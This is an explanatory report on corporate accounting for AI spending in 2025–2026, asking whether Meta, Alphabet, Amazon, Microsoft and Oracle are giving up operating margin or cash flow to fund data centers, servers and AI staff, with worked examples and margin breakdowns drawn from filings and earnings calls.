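# Whether profitable companies are cutting margins to fund AI spending: the evidence of corporate financial reports

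## How AI spending reaches a company's accounts

Corporate spending on artificial intelligence (AI) goes mainly to servers with specialized chips, the data centers that house them, computing capacity rented from other firms, and the pay of the people who develop AI systems. Much of the money comes from companies that were large and profitable before the AI boom. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on servers, buildings and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech's AI spending plans reach $725 billion*. Both totals exclude Oracle, the fifth very large builder of data centers, and include some spending that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's forecast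 of $220 billion, the largest of the four, covers more than its cloud business.

People disagree about who bears this cost. A company can accept a lower profit this year, return less cash to shareholders, borrow, or cut other budgets, and it can charge part of the cost against profits in later years. These choices affect different parts of the accounts, and people often misunderstand one another because they are looking at different lines of the same report.

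### The three statements

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. They also file a Form 8-K for notable events between those reports, including the release of quarterly earnings. Most of the information relevant to this report is in the income statement, the cash flow statement and the balance sheet.

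The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares the income statement to a flight of stairs, with revenue at the top. Revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold is gross profit. Subtracting research, marketing and administration as well gives operating income. Adjusting that for interest, gains and losses on investments, and tax gives net income, the last step. Dividing gross profit, operating income and net income by revenue gives the gross, operating and net margins, respectively. In this report, "margin" alone means the operating margin.

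Whether a company's profitability appears to have fallen can depend on which margin is used. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended in June lists revenue of $119.8 billion, operating income of $40.8 billion (a 34% margin) and net income of $112.2 billion (a 94% margin). The gap came from $98.0 billion of "other income", largely increases in the value of shares that Alphabet owns in other companies. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that those holdings lost $8.7 billion on paper in the next quarter. Operating income barely changed, at $40.6 billion, but net income fell to $26.2 billion, or 21% of revenue, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with running Google.

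Some analysts prefer an adjusted margin, which excludes specific one-off charges from the operating margin. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) recorded $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.2 billion of severance pay; without them, its margin would have been about 37% instead of 31%. Choosing which charges to exclude takes judgment, and excluding severance is hard to justify if the layoffs were connected with the AI budget.

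The cash flow statement shows money entering and leaving the company, in three parts. The first gives operating cash flow, the cash the business produces before it pays for long-lived assets. The second covers investment, including capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and data centers. The third covers financing, which means borrowing and repaying, issuing and buying back shares, and paying dividends. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.

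In the second quarter, for example, Meta's net income was $15.8 billion. To calculate operating cash flow, Meta added back $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization (the part of the cost of assets bought earlier that was charged to the quarter) and $7.7 billion of pay in shares, since neither used cash. Deferred taxes and differences in the timing of payments added about $2.0 billion more, bringing operating cash flow to $31.9 billion. Meta spent $31.1 billion of that on capital expenditure, leaving free cash flow of $784 million.

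US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, and companies calculate it slightly differently. Meta, for example, also subtracts the principal it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. It reasons that it needs the equipment however it obtains it.

The balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a single day. When a company buys a server for cash, the server replaces the cash and total assets do not change. The part of the price not yet recorded as an expense on the income statement stays under property and equipment. Meta's property and equipment grew from $176.4 billion to $225.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

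Signed promises to pay later, such as purchase and lease commitments, are mostly missing from all three tables. Companies disclose them in notes to the accounts and on earnings calls. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's management telling analysts in October that the company had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Management also uses earnings calls and releases to give guidance, its published forecast of revenue, expenses, profit or capital expenditure.

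### Buying, renting and hiring

In its expense guidance for 2026, Meta attributed most of the expected growth to infrastructure, specifically higher depreciation, payments to outside cloud providers and the running costs of its own data centers. The second-largest contributor was employee pay, driven by hiring technical staff, particularly for AI. Purchased equipment, rented computing and salaries can all serve the same AI project, but companies record them as expenses over very different periods.

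When a company buys a server, it pays the cash up front but deducts the cost from profit over several years. Each year's deduction, called depreciation, is the price divided by the server's useful life, the number of years over which the company chooses to spread the cost. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet set useful lives of generally six years for servers and network equipment and seven to 40 years for data center and office buildings. It does not depreciate land. Whether six years is realistic for AI chips is disputed.

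Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so cash spent on a half-built data center or on servers still being assembled has not yet reduced reported profit. This delay is especially visible during a building boom. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together recorded $133 billion of capital expenditure and $41.6 billion of depreciation, according to Calcalist's *The AI spending surge has a catch*. Capital expenditure had grown by 70% in a year and depreciation by 37%.

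Even the capital expenditure in a cash flow statement can lag behind deliveries, because it includes purchases only when the company pays for them. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

Alphabet records most of the depreciation of its technical infrastructure under "cost of revenues", along with the electricity and network capacity that the machines use. The depreciation therefore lowers gross margin as well as operating margin. Alphabet expenses electricity as it uses it, rather than spreading the cost over a useful life as it does with equipment.

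A company that rents computing from another firm's cloud service by the hour or month records the bill as an expense in the period when it uses the service. The expense reduces profit and operating cash flow at about the same time, with small differences due to payment dates, and does not change capital expenditure. Two companies with identical AI workloads can therefore report very different capital expenditure if one owns its servers and the other rents.

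The effect of a long lease on operating margin depends on how the lease is classified. Under an operating lease, the tenant spreads the rent evenly over the term as an operating cost. Under a finance lease, it treats the building or equipment as its own property, depreciating it and recording interest on the debt to the landlord. That interest is deducted after operating income is calculated, so a finance lease reduces operating margin somewhat less than an operating lease does.

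Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on how long the tenant expects the asset to last. US rules treat it as a finance lease when, among other tests, the term covers most of the asset's remaining life. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of how long data centers and offices last from 15 years to 25, so a 15-year lease that would have covered a building's whole life now covers only 60% of it. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that more of its future data center leases would be operating leases as a result, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital expenditure but not operating leases. Its capital expenditure guidance for 2026 fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July, and the July table in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*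 lists the new figure with the remark "but still $190b". Most of that cut seems to have come from classifying leases differently. In October Microsoft lowered its guidance again, to $170 billion, which it attributed to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

The third kind of spending is pay. A company records a researcher's salary as an expense, and pays it in cash, in the period when the researcher does the work. It does not record the salary as an asset and depreciate it, even if the resulting model earns money for years.

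Alphabet values a share award at the share price on the day of the grant and records that value as an expense, spread evenly over the period the employee must stay to receive the shares. An award worth $4 million that requires four years of service adds $1 million a year to expenses, but Alphabet pays the employee no cash for it. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company.

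Paying employees in shares still uses some cash. Employees owe income tax when they receive the shares, and companies commonly hold back some of the shares and pay the tax authority in cash. Meta paid $4.3 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. It records the payment under financing, so the payment does not reduce free cash flow, although it is a cost of employing people.

The table compares $6 billion spent by each route in one year. It assumes that the servers enter service on the first day and last six years, and that a third of the staff cost is paid in shares. It excludes tax.

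| $6 billion spent on | Charged against first-year operating income | Taken from first-year free cash flow | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $1 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Rented cloud computing | $6 billion | $6 billion | none |
| Researchers' salaries and shares | $6 billion | $4 billion | none |

### A worked example

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion and operating income of $35 billion, a margin of 35%. At the start of the year it spends $24 billion on servers with a six-year life and $16 billion on buildings with a 25-year life. This 60/40 split is similar to Alphabet's in the third quarter of 2026, when about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers.

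Free cash flow falls by the full $40 billion. The income statement takes a much smaller charge:

- servers: $24 billion ÷ 6 = $4.0 billion a year
- buildings: $16 billion ÷ 25 = $0.64 billion a year

Depreciation rises by about $4.6 billion. If revenue does not grow, operating income drops to about $30.4 billion and the margin to about 30.4%.

The margin would return to 35% if the company added about $7.1 billion of revenue with no other costs, since (30.36 + 7.1) ÷ (100 + 7.1) ≈ 0.35. A reader who looked only at the margin would then miss the $40 billion of spending.

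The result is sensitive to the assumption of no other costs, which is generous because AI services also need electricity and staff. If each new dollar of revenue added 50 cents of such costs, the company would need about $31 billion of new revenue to restore its margin.

Companies in a building boom usually keep spending after the first year. If the company in this example spends another $40 billion every year, its free cash flow stays $40 billion below its old level each year, but depreciation accumulates. With flat revenue, its margin would be 25.7% in the second year and 7.2% in the sixth, when depreciation on six years of purchases would be deducted from profit. To hold the margin at 35% through the sixth year, revenue would have to grow by an average of about 6% a year if the growth brought no other costs, or about 19% a year if each added dollar of revenue brought 50 cents of other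 costs. Growth that fast is hard to achieve, but Alphabet's revenue rose 25% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A company that builds heavily can keep its margin as long as its sales keep climbing, but a slowdown in sales would hurt it much more than before the spending began.

The source of the $40 billion does not affect any of these margins. If the company borrowed all of it at 5%, the $2 billion of yearly interest would reduce net income but not operating income, which is calculated before interest, so the first-year margin would still be 30.4%. The margin would be the same if the company had canceled a share buyback or sold new shares instead.

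### Falling margins and the source of the cash

Whether companies are cutting margins to fund AI is two questions that need different evidence. The income statement shows whether a company keeps less of each dollar of sales. The cash flow statement, especially its financing section, shows where the company got the money, and the balance sheet can be used to check how much debt has built up and how much cash remains.

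A company that buys servers pays for them first, and its margin falls later as it records depreciation. The lower margin is a result of the spending and doesn't provide money for it, so the phrase "cutting margins to fund AI spending" reverses the order of events. The phrase fits rented computing and salaries better, because the company records those expenses at about the same time as it pays them. If it spends more on them without raising its revenue, it gives up current profit.

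In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta were two of the biggest spenders. Alphabet's margin was higher than a year earlier, but its free cash flow was negative $5.9 billion. Meta's margin had fallen by 12 percentage points, while its free cash flow was still slightly positive. Which company looks under strain therefore depends on whether a reader uses the income statements or the cash flow statements.

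Free cash flow can fall for reasons other than capital expenditure. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when capital expenditure was 121% of operating cash flow, as Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Management blamed mainly the capital expenditure, but also named a European Commission fine and a build-up of TPU systems, the AI computers that Alphabet designs and has begun to sell. TPUs that Alphabet keeps for its own data centers count as capital expenditure, but those it builds for customers are inventory until delivery, so they reduce operating cash flow instead.

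## The main answers to the question and who gives them

People who disagree about who pays for AI are often looking at different companies. Meta builds data centers mainly for its own apps. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of their capacity to customers. Most other companies build no data centers and only buy AI services. Each of the five answers below fits some of these companies better than others, and several can be true of the same company.

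### Companies are choosing lower margins

Meta's management is the most open about how AI spending affects profit. On January 28, 2026, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that Meta was using the strength of its business to "reinvest a lot of the revenue" in AI infrastructure and staff. She still expected operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to Meta's transcript. When an analyst took this to mean that profit would grow faster than it had the year before, Li corrected him, saying she was comparing "absolute dollars, not year-over-year growth".

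Meta's stated aim for several years has been to increase its total operating profit over time, which it can do even if its margin falls. For example, if revenue grows by 25% and operating income by only 1%, a 40% margin falls to about 32%.

On Meta's July 29 call, an analyst asked why the company was buying computing capacity from other firms while receiving offers for its own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, replied that selling all of its capacity to "take a short-term profit" would be foolish, because AI services built on that capacity would be worth several times as much (Meta, 2026). He also called the investment "a big bet".

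In October, Zuckerberg applied similar reasoning to Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, which does tasks such as shopping for users. Muse uses a great deal of computing, and its basic functions are free. Zuckerberg said that cash from the core business would let Meta expand Muse before it made money, according to a translation of the earnings call on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (*Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*, 2026). He expected Muse's computing efficiency to improve at least tenfold within a year and thought it could be highly profitable within several years.

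Some analysts defend Meta's spending on AI. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, a note on the third quarter of 2025, argued that Meta needs its own AI models because running someone else's at its scale would sharply reduce its margins. Meta's margin had already fallen by three percentage points to 40% that quarter. If Morningstar is right, Meta could not have kept the previous year's margin by choosing not to build models, so that margin is the wrong comparison. Morgan Stanley's analysts also recommend the shares, but they expect Meta's costs to grow. In November 2026 they raised their forecast of Meta's 2027 expenses by $14 billion to $227 billion and cut their forecast of that year's earnings per share by 13%, according to 新浪财经's *大摩重算Meta这本账* (2026).

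Critics mostly accept that Meta is doing this on purpose but doubt that it will pay off. In July, Deutsche Bank's analysts saw little sign that generative AI was bringing in extra revenue on Instagram and Facebook, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). Two days later, Li told analysts that improved AI models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases after an ad, by 15.7%. Those are Meta's own measurements, and she did not give their value in dollars. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, is worried about the technology giants more broadly. She estimates that their capital expenditure is growing by about 50% this year and their revenue by 20%, according to 许's *Meta三季报前瞻*. She noted that most forecasts assume AI revenue will catch up in the second half of 2027.

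If companies are deliberately accepting lower margins to fund investment, their expenses should grow faster than revenue, mainly because of infrastructure and technical staff, while operating income holds up in dollars. Margins should still be lower after excluding legal charges and severance. Meta's results fit this pattern so far. In the second quarter, operating income excluding those items rose 9%, while revenue rose 28%. In the third, operating income excluding a large legal settlement rose 11%, while revenue rose 26%.

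A planned cut in margins should also appear in a company's guidance before it appears in its results. Meta's second-quarter expenses were 8.4% above analysts' forecasts, according to S&P Global (2026), but they were still within Meta's own plan. In July the company left the top of its full-year expense range at $169 billion, the same as in January.

### Margins are holding, and the strain is on cash

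Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, made the case for this answer at an investor conference on March 3, 2026. According to the transcript from Alphabet (2026), depreciation had risen from about $15 billion in 2024 to $21 billion in 2025, yet the company had widened its operating margin somewhat, which she called "hard to do." She said Alphabet was spending because customers had for several quarters wanted more from Google Cloud, its cloud computing business, than it could supply, so finishing a data center early meant earning revenue early.

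Ashkenazi also described how Alphabet decides what to spend. It adds up the computing that its own products and its cloud customers want, works out the cost, and estimates what each use should earn. Some returns are close and fairly certain, while others are as distant as those of Waymo, its self-driving car business, were five or ten years ago. Staff then track the results and move capacity if demand turns out differently. Alphabet expected just over half of its computing for machine learning in 2026 to go to the cloud business. The procedure is sensible, but it depends on internal estimates that outsiders cannot check.

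Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, likewise said on October 28, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reported the remark alongside 48% revenue growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had each added long-term contracts worth at least $100 billion, according to *AI绑架美股七姐妹* (2026) from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

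Contracts like these go into a company's order backlog, the value of services that customers have signed up for but not yet received. The backlog was about $677 billion at Microsoft, $578 billion at Amazon's cloud business and $561 billion at Google Cloud. Alphabet expects more than half of Google Cloud's backlog to become revenue within two years. Like purchase commitments, a backlog does not yet appear on the income statement.

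Backlogs are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of profit. They include the revenue a company expects but not the cost of providing the service, and they depend on customers being able to pay. If the new OpenAI and Anthropic contracts are both in Amazon's backlog, two customers that need outside funding make up at least a third of it. An investor whom 虎嗅网 interviewed also worried about circular financing, in which chipmakers and cloud companies lend to customers or guarantee their debts, and the customers spend the money on chips and computing. This makes demand look stronger than it would if customers spent only their own money.

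If this answer is right, revenue from AI services should grow fast enough to cover the rising depreciation, so the margin stays level or improves. Free cash flow should still fall sharply, as Amazon's did over the past year, from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion. The company-wide margin is an imprecise test because a strong advertising or retail business can hide a weak return on AI. Better tests are the cloud division's operating income and whether the backlog turns into revenue on schedule.

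### Reported margins are too high

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the healthy margins are partly an effect of accounting. He accuses the big AI spenders of assuming that AI chips will last longer than they will. He estimates that this could inflate their profits by about $176 billion in total from 2026 to 2028, 虎嗅网 reported.

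The worked example in the previous section shows why the assumption matters so much. A company with $100 billion of revenue spread the $24 billion cost of its servers over six years, and its margin fell from 35% to 30.4%. If it had spread the cost over three years, the yearly charge would have been $8 billion instead of $4 billion, and the margin would have been 26.4%. The cash spent and the total charge over the servers' life are the same in both cases, so a useful life that is too long only moves profit from later years into earlier ones. If the servers became worthless after three years of the six-year schedule, the company would still have $12 billion of their cost on its balance sheet and would have to deduct all of it at once as an impairment, or write-down.

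A milder version of this answer relies only on the delay between spending and depreciation, not on anyone having chosen the wrong useful life. Finance chiefs do not dispute the delay. Ashkenazi said in March that Alphabet's depreciation was "only going to grow" because of what it had already spent.

Some arguments for this view are weaker than they look. 虎嗅网 concludes that Amazon's equipment is losing value faster than the company makes money, because its depreciation and amortization over the past 12 months ($79.3 billion) exceeded its net income in the same period a year earlier ($76.5 billion). That does not follow, because net income is what remains after a company deducts depreciation. The comparison does show how large these charges have become.

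Steady margins today are consistent with both Burry's view and Ashkenazi's. Burry's view would gain support if several companies shortened the useful lives of their servers, retired them early or wrote them down. Margins would then fall even if sales kept to plan. If customers are still paying good prices to use five- and six-year-old AI chips, he is wrong about how long the chips last, although margins could still fall as ordinary depreciation catches up with spending.

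### Other budgets are paying

A company can also protect its margin by spending less on something else. At the March conference, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Ashkenazi how Alphabet was managing its other costs with so much depreciation on the way. She mentioned removing layers of management, a voluntary exit program for employees, and using AI in the company's own work, including writing code and managing its cash. She said Alphabet needed such efforts "so that we can have more money to reinvest in the business", though some of the savings might go to profit instead. Her answer indicates fairly directly that savings on staff help pay for investment, although she did not give the amount.

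Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta said in October it would move money to AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality and smart glasses division. Zuckerberg expects the division's operating loss to narrow to about $15 billion in 2027. Some of that improvement would come from subscriptions rather than cuts to virtual reality, since he also expects Muse to help sell them to people who own Meta's glasses.

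Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in May. By the end of September it had 66,000 employees, 12% fewer than three months earlier. At the same time, its hiring of AI specialists was pushing pay up, so Meta was partly shifting from some employees to more expensive ones.

Executives' explanations of layoffs may be unreliable, because "we are making room for AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak", and outsiders can rarely tell which is true. A company may also cut jobs because AI now does some of the work, which is different from cutting useful work to pay for AI.

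Job cuts also save little compared with what the largest builders of AI infrastructure spend. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 8,000 jobs had cost Meta $400,000 a year, the saving would be $3.2 billion, or about 2% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The same saving could cover the entire AI bill of a company that only rents AI services.

If companies are funding AI by moving money from other budgets, payroll and other costs unrelated to AI should grow more slowly than revenue, or shrink, while AI costs rise. A complete transfer would leave the margin unchanged, so it would be missed by looking at the margin alone. Severance pay obscures this pattern in the first few quarters because it raises expenses before the savings arrive.

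### At most companies, AI is too small to see

One answer is that AI spending is too small to detect in the margins of most companies, which do not train AI models or build data centers. The case for this is largely arithmetic. A company with $3 billion of revenue that buys AI subscriptions for 10,000 employees at $30 a month each spends $3.6 million a year, or 0.12% of revenue. If its margin was 10%, the subscriptions would lower it to 9.88%. An ordinary change in wages, prices or exchange rates would hide a drop that small.

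Even a large AI purchase can be small relative to the buyer's revenue. Apple announced in January that it would pay Google about $1 billion a year for the Gemini models behind a new version of Siri, its assistant, according to 虎嗅网. Apple's revenue in its latest financial year was $478.8 billion, so the contract costs about 0.2% of sales. Apple also spends money developing its own AI, but its total capital expenditure for the year was only $9 billion, down 29%.

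The spending is also scattered across software subscriptions, cloud bills, consultants' fees, and the time employees spend learning new tools. Companies do not normally report these as one AI expense, so even a determined reader might not be able to add them up.

AI bills could become large enough to show up in financial reports if companies start using AI much more heavily. Many AI services charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an AI agent that works for hours can use a great many tokens. Meta, an unusually heavy user of AI, named payments to other companies for AI tokens among the main reasons its expenses grew in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

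AI can affect a company's margin even if the company spends very little on it. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) reported in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* that demand from AI data centers has made memory chips more expensive, and that Apple has raised prices on products such as MacBooks and iPads. If memory prices reduced Apple's margin, AI would be the cause, but Apple would not be giving up margin to fund its own AI projects.

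If this answer is right, margins at companies that use a lot of AI should move much like those at similar companies that use little, and managers should attribute the changes to the usual causes, such as prices, wages and demand. A flat margin alone would not prove it, because a company that spent 2% of revenue on AI and saved 2% elsewhere would also have a flat margin, even though its AI spending was far from trivial.

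### Where the answers disagree

The disagreement is partly about which measure to use. Meta's management asks to be judged by operating income in dollars, Ashkenazi stressed the margin and the return on each investment, and many investors now look first at free cash flow. 虎嗅网 found that shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which had negative free cash flow, fell in October, while shares in Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, which had positive free cash flow, held steady. Tesla's margin was only 2.6%, so investors do not seem to have been judging these companies by margin. But six companies are too few to prove much, and Alphabet's search advertising had also disappointed investors.

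People also disagree about how much of a change in margin is due to AI. Meta (2026) reported a 20% margin for the third quarter, down from 40% a year earlier, but a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of teenagers accounted for about 15 points of that 20-point drop. The other five points are harder to attribute because Meta's servers run its older systems for choosing posts and ads as well as its new AI products. If AI has made the ads more effective, some of the revenue used to calculate the margin is also due to AI.

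Burry and the finance chiefs disagree about the timing of costs, but the timing of revenue also matters. A 2026 margin may be too flattering because it leaves out much of the depreciation on equipment that companies have already ordered, but it may also be too harsh, since it leaves out whatever that equipment will earn.

A company's accounts do not record what it would have done without its AI spending, so they cannot establish what it gave up. The money Meta is taking out of virtual reality could have gone to shareholders, or the company might have cut that budget anyway after years of losses. Sources also differ on why Meta plans to create a new class of nonvoting shares. Gerut describes the plan as a way to keep funding AI, whereas 东方财富网 lists other purposes, including employee pay and acquisitions, and reports that Meta had no specific plan to raise money.

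The last dispute is whether a few giants can represent profitable companies in general. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $202.9 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter alone, so they can represent where most of the money goes, but not what a typical company is doing. Stock market averages do not show what a typical company is doing either, because seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One of the seven is Nvidia, which sells AI chips to several of the others. Its profits rise when they spend more, so the index's average margin could rise even if the chip buyers' margins fell.

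## Whether operating margins have fallen at the largest AI spenders

Among the five largest AI spenders, only Meta's operating margin has fallen substantially. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had higher margins in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Alphabet's reported margin also rose, but a large fine had lowered the year-earlier figure. Excluding that fine, its margin fell by about two percentage points.

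The table shows operating income as a percentage of revenue. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their annual figures combine the four quarters closest to each calendar year. Oracle's latest quarter ran from June to August. The figures in brackets exclude large legal and severance charges.

| Operating margin, % | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
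| Alphabet | 32.1 | 32.0 | 30.5 (33.9) | 31.8 |
| Amazon | 10.8 | 11.2 | 9.7 (12.0) | 13.9 |
| Meta | 42.2 | 41.4 | 40.1 | 20.1 (35.4) |
| Microsoft | 45.0 | 46.7 | 48.9 | 49.8 |
| Oracle | 30.3 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 34.8 |

Changes in each company's margin over time are more informative than comparisons between companies. Amazon's margin is low because most of its revenue comes from retail, and Microsoft's is high because software costs little to copy. Between 2024 and 2025, no company's margin moved by more than two points, although 2025 set a record for capital expenditure. Most of the movement came in 2026.

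### Meta

Meta's operating margin for the second quarter of 2026 is the easiest to break down, because Meta (2026) reported each type of expense for both years. Dividing each expense by revenue shows which ones lowered the margin.

| Share of Meta's revenue, % | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 27.2 | 35.6 | +8.4 |
| General and administrative | 5.6 | 9.2 | +3.6 |
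| Cost of revenue | 17.9 | 18.6 | +0.8 |
| Marketing and sales | 6.3 | 5.6 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | 43.0 | 30.9 | −12.1 |

Research and development spending accounts for more than two-thirds of the fall. It grew by 67% over the year, while revenue grew by 28%. If it had grown only as fast as revenue, Meta would have spent $5.1 billion less that quarter.

The increase in Meta's general and administrative costs came from $2.40 billion of legal charges, equal to 3.9% of revenue, and not from AI. Without those charges, these costs would have been 5.3% of revenue, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier.

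Severance pay of $1.18 billion lowered the margin by another 1.9 points. Together the two charges account for 5.9 points of the 12.1-point fall. Without them, the margin would have been 36.8%, down 6.2 points from 43.0% in the second quarter of 2025, for which Meta named no comparable charges.

Meta did not say how it split the severance among the four expense lines. Even if all of it went into research and development, that line would have risen by 6.4 points without it. So research and development accounts for the whole adjusted fall, and small savings elsewhere roughly offset the increase in cost of revenue.

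Meta's cash flow statement suggests that depreciation on AI servers accounts for less than half of the extra research cost. Depreciation and amortization across the whole company rose from 9.1% of revenue to 10.5%, which explains only 1.3 points of the 6.2-point increase. Share-based pay rose from 10.2% to 12.6%, or 2.4 points, though part of that may belong to the severance. The remaining 2.5 points or so came from other costs, such as salaries, rented computing, AI tokens and electricity.

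About four-fifths of the adjusted fall therefore came from costs that Meta deducts from profit as it incurs them. This is more consistent with a company giving up current profit for AI than with a fall caused by depreciation on earlier purchases. It also means that most of the depreciation on what Meta has recently built is still to come.

Meta's operating margin also fell suddenly. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 40.6%, less than one point below the 41.5% of a year earlier. Research and development spending had risen by 2.7 points, to 31.4% of revenue, but a combined fall of 2.1 points in marketing and administration offset most of that increase. The next quarter, research and development spending rose from $17.7 billion to $21.7 billion, and severance can explain at most $1.2 billion of the increase.

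The fall in Meta's operating margin came from its apps business, which includes Facebook and Instagram. That business had a margin of 38.8% in the second quarter, or about 43% without the legal charges, down from 53.0% a year earlier. The operating loss at Reality Labs rose from $4.5 billion to $4.6 billion over the same period, but shrank relative to Meta's revenue. Meta evidently charges most of its new AI costs to the apps business.

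Meta does not separate research that improves today's ads from research on models and agents that have barely begun to earn money, so it is hard to say how profitable the apps themselves are. AI research recorded under research and development lowered the margin by at most 8.4 points, the full rise in that expense, which also includes ordinary software engineering.

The distortion was much larger in the third quarter, when Meta reported a margin of 20.1%. According to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Q3营收同比增长26%至646亿美元* (2026), published on a Chinese financial news site, Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for its settlement with state attorneys general, and operating income would have been $22.88 billion without it. That gives an adjusted margin of 35.4%, compared with 40.1% a year earlier.

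Meta's adjusted margin kept falling between the second and third quarters, from 36.8% to 35.4%. The year-over-year fall was smaller in the third quarter (4.7 points) than in the second (6.2 points) because the margin was lower in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second quarter of that year.

Over the first three quarters combined, Meta's reported operating margin was 30.1%, down from 41.5% in the same months of 2025. Excluding legal and severance charges, it was 37.5%. Those charges therefore account for roughly 7 of the 11 points of decline, and the cost of running and developing the business accounts for the other 4. Meta's forecasts imply a fourth-quarter margin of about 33%, compared with 41% a year earlier, so the decline will probably continue.

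It makes sense to exclude the legal charges when measuring AI's effect on Meta's margin, but a shareholder should count them, because costs that return every few months are not really one-off. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, had warned of further legal and regulatory risks, including trials over harm to young people. The newspaper also put the settlement at $18 billion, well above the third-quarter charge.

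Meta's severance costs are harder to separate from its AI spending, because it may have cut the jobs partly to free up money for AI. If so, the AI-related fall in its second-quarter operating margin was closer to 8 percentage points than to 6.

### Alphabet

Alphabet spent more on infrastructure than Meta did in the second quarter of 2026, yet its operating margin rose from 32.4% to 34.0%. The margin rose mainly because cost of revenues fell from 40.5% of revenue to 38.4%, even though it includes most of the depreciation on Alphabet's servers. Research and development rose 0.9 points to 15.2% of revenue, a much smaller increase than Meta's. Marketing fell slightly as a share of revenue, and administration did not change.

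In the first half of the year, Alphabet's depreciation was 43% higher than in the first half of 2025, while revenue was 23% higher, according to figures in its quarterly filing. But depreciation started from a low base, so it rose only from 5.1% of revenue to 5.9%. Other costs in the same line, which include payments to partners that send Google search traffic, grew slowly enough to offset that increase.

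The year-earlier quarter included a $1.4 billion legal charge. Without it, that quarter's margin would have been 33.9%, and Alphabet's margin would have been flat year over year. However, Alphabet's administrative costs, which include such charges, rose by $2.2 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. If unusual charges caused that increase too, the underlying margin rose, so it is safest to say only that the margin did not fall.

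Alphabet's operating margin would have fallen without Google Cloud. Cloud's revenue grew from $13.6 billion to $24.8 billion, and its operating margin rose from 20.7% to 35.6%. About 53 cents of each added dollar of Cloud revenue became operating income. Relative to total company revenue, Cloud's higher profit added 4.4 points to Alphabet's margin. Management had already pointed to Cloud's widening margin in the first quarter, as S&P Global (2026) noted, and had acknowledged that Cloud revenue would have grown faster if Google had more capacity.

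Google Cloud's margin excludes the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models. Alphabet divides its results among Google Services (search, YouTube, Android and so on), Google Cloud and Other Bets, which include Waymo. It reports the cost of developing these models separately from all three, in a line called "Alphabet-level activities" that also includes some corporate costs and certain fines and settlements. The loss on this line grew from $3.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or from 3.5% of revenue to 4.8%.

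As a result, operating margins rose more at Google Services (by almost two percentage points, to about 42%) and Google Cloud (by 15 points) than at Alphabet as a whole (by 1.6 points).

If Cloud had borne half of the Alphabet-level loss, roughly in line with its share of Alphabet's computing for machine learning, its second-quarter margin would have been about 24% instead of 35.6%. Its margin a year earlier would have been about 8% instead of 20.7%. This estimate is crude because not all of that loss is AI research, but it suggests that where Alphabet records its research heavily affects the level of Cloud's margin and not its improvement over the year.

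Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives third-quarter operating income of $40.58 billion on revenue of $127.58 billion, a margin of 31.8%. That was 1.3 points higher than in the third quarter of 2025, when Alphabet took a $3.5 billion charge for a European Commission fine. Excluding that charge, the 2025 margin was 33.9%, so the margin fell by 2.1 points.

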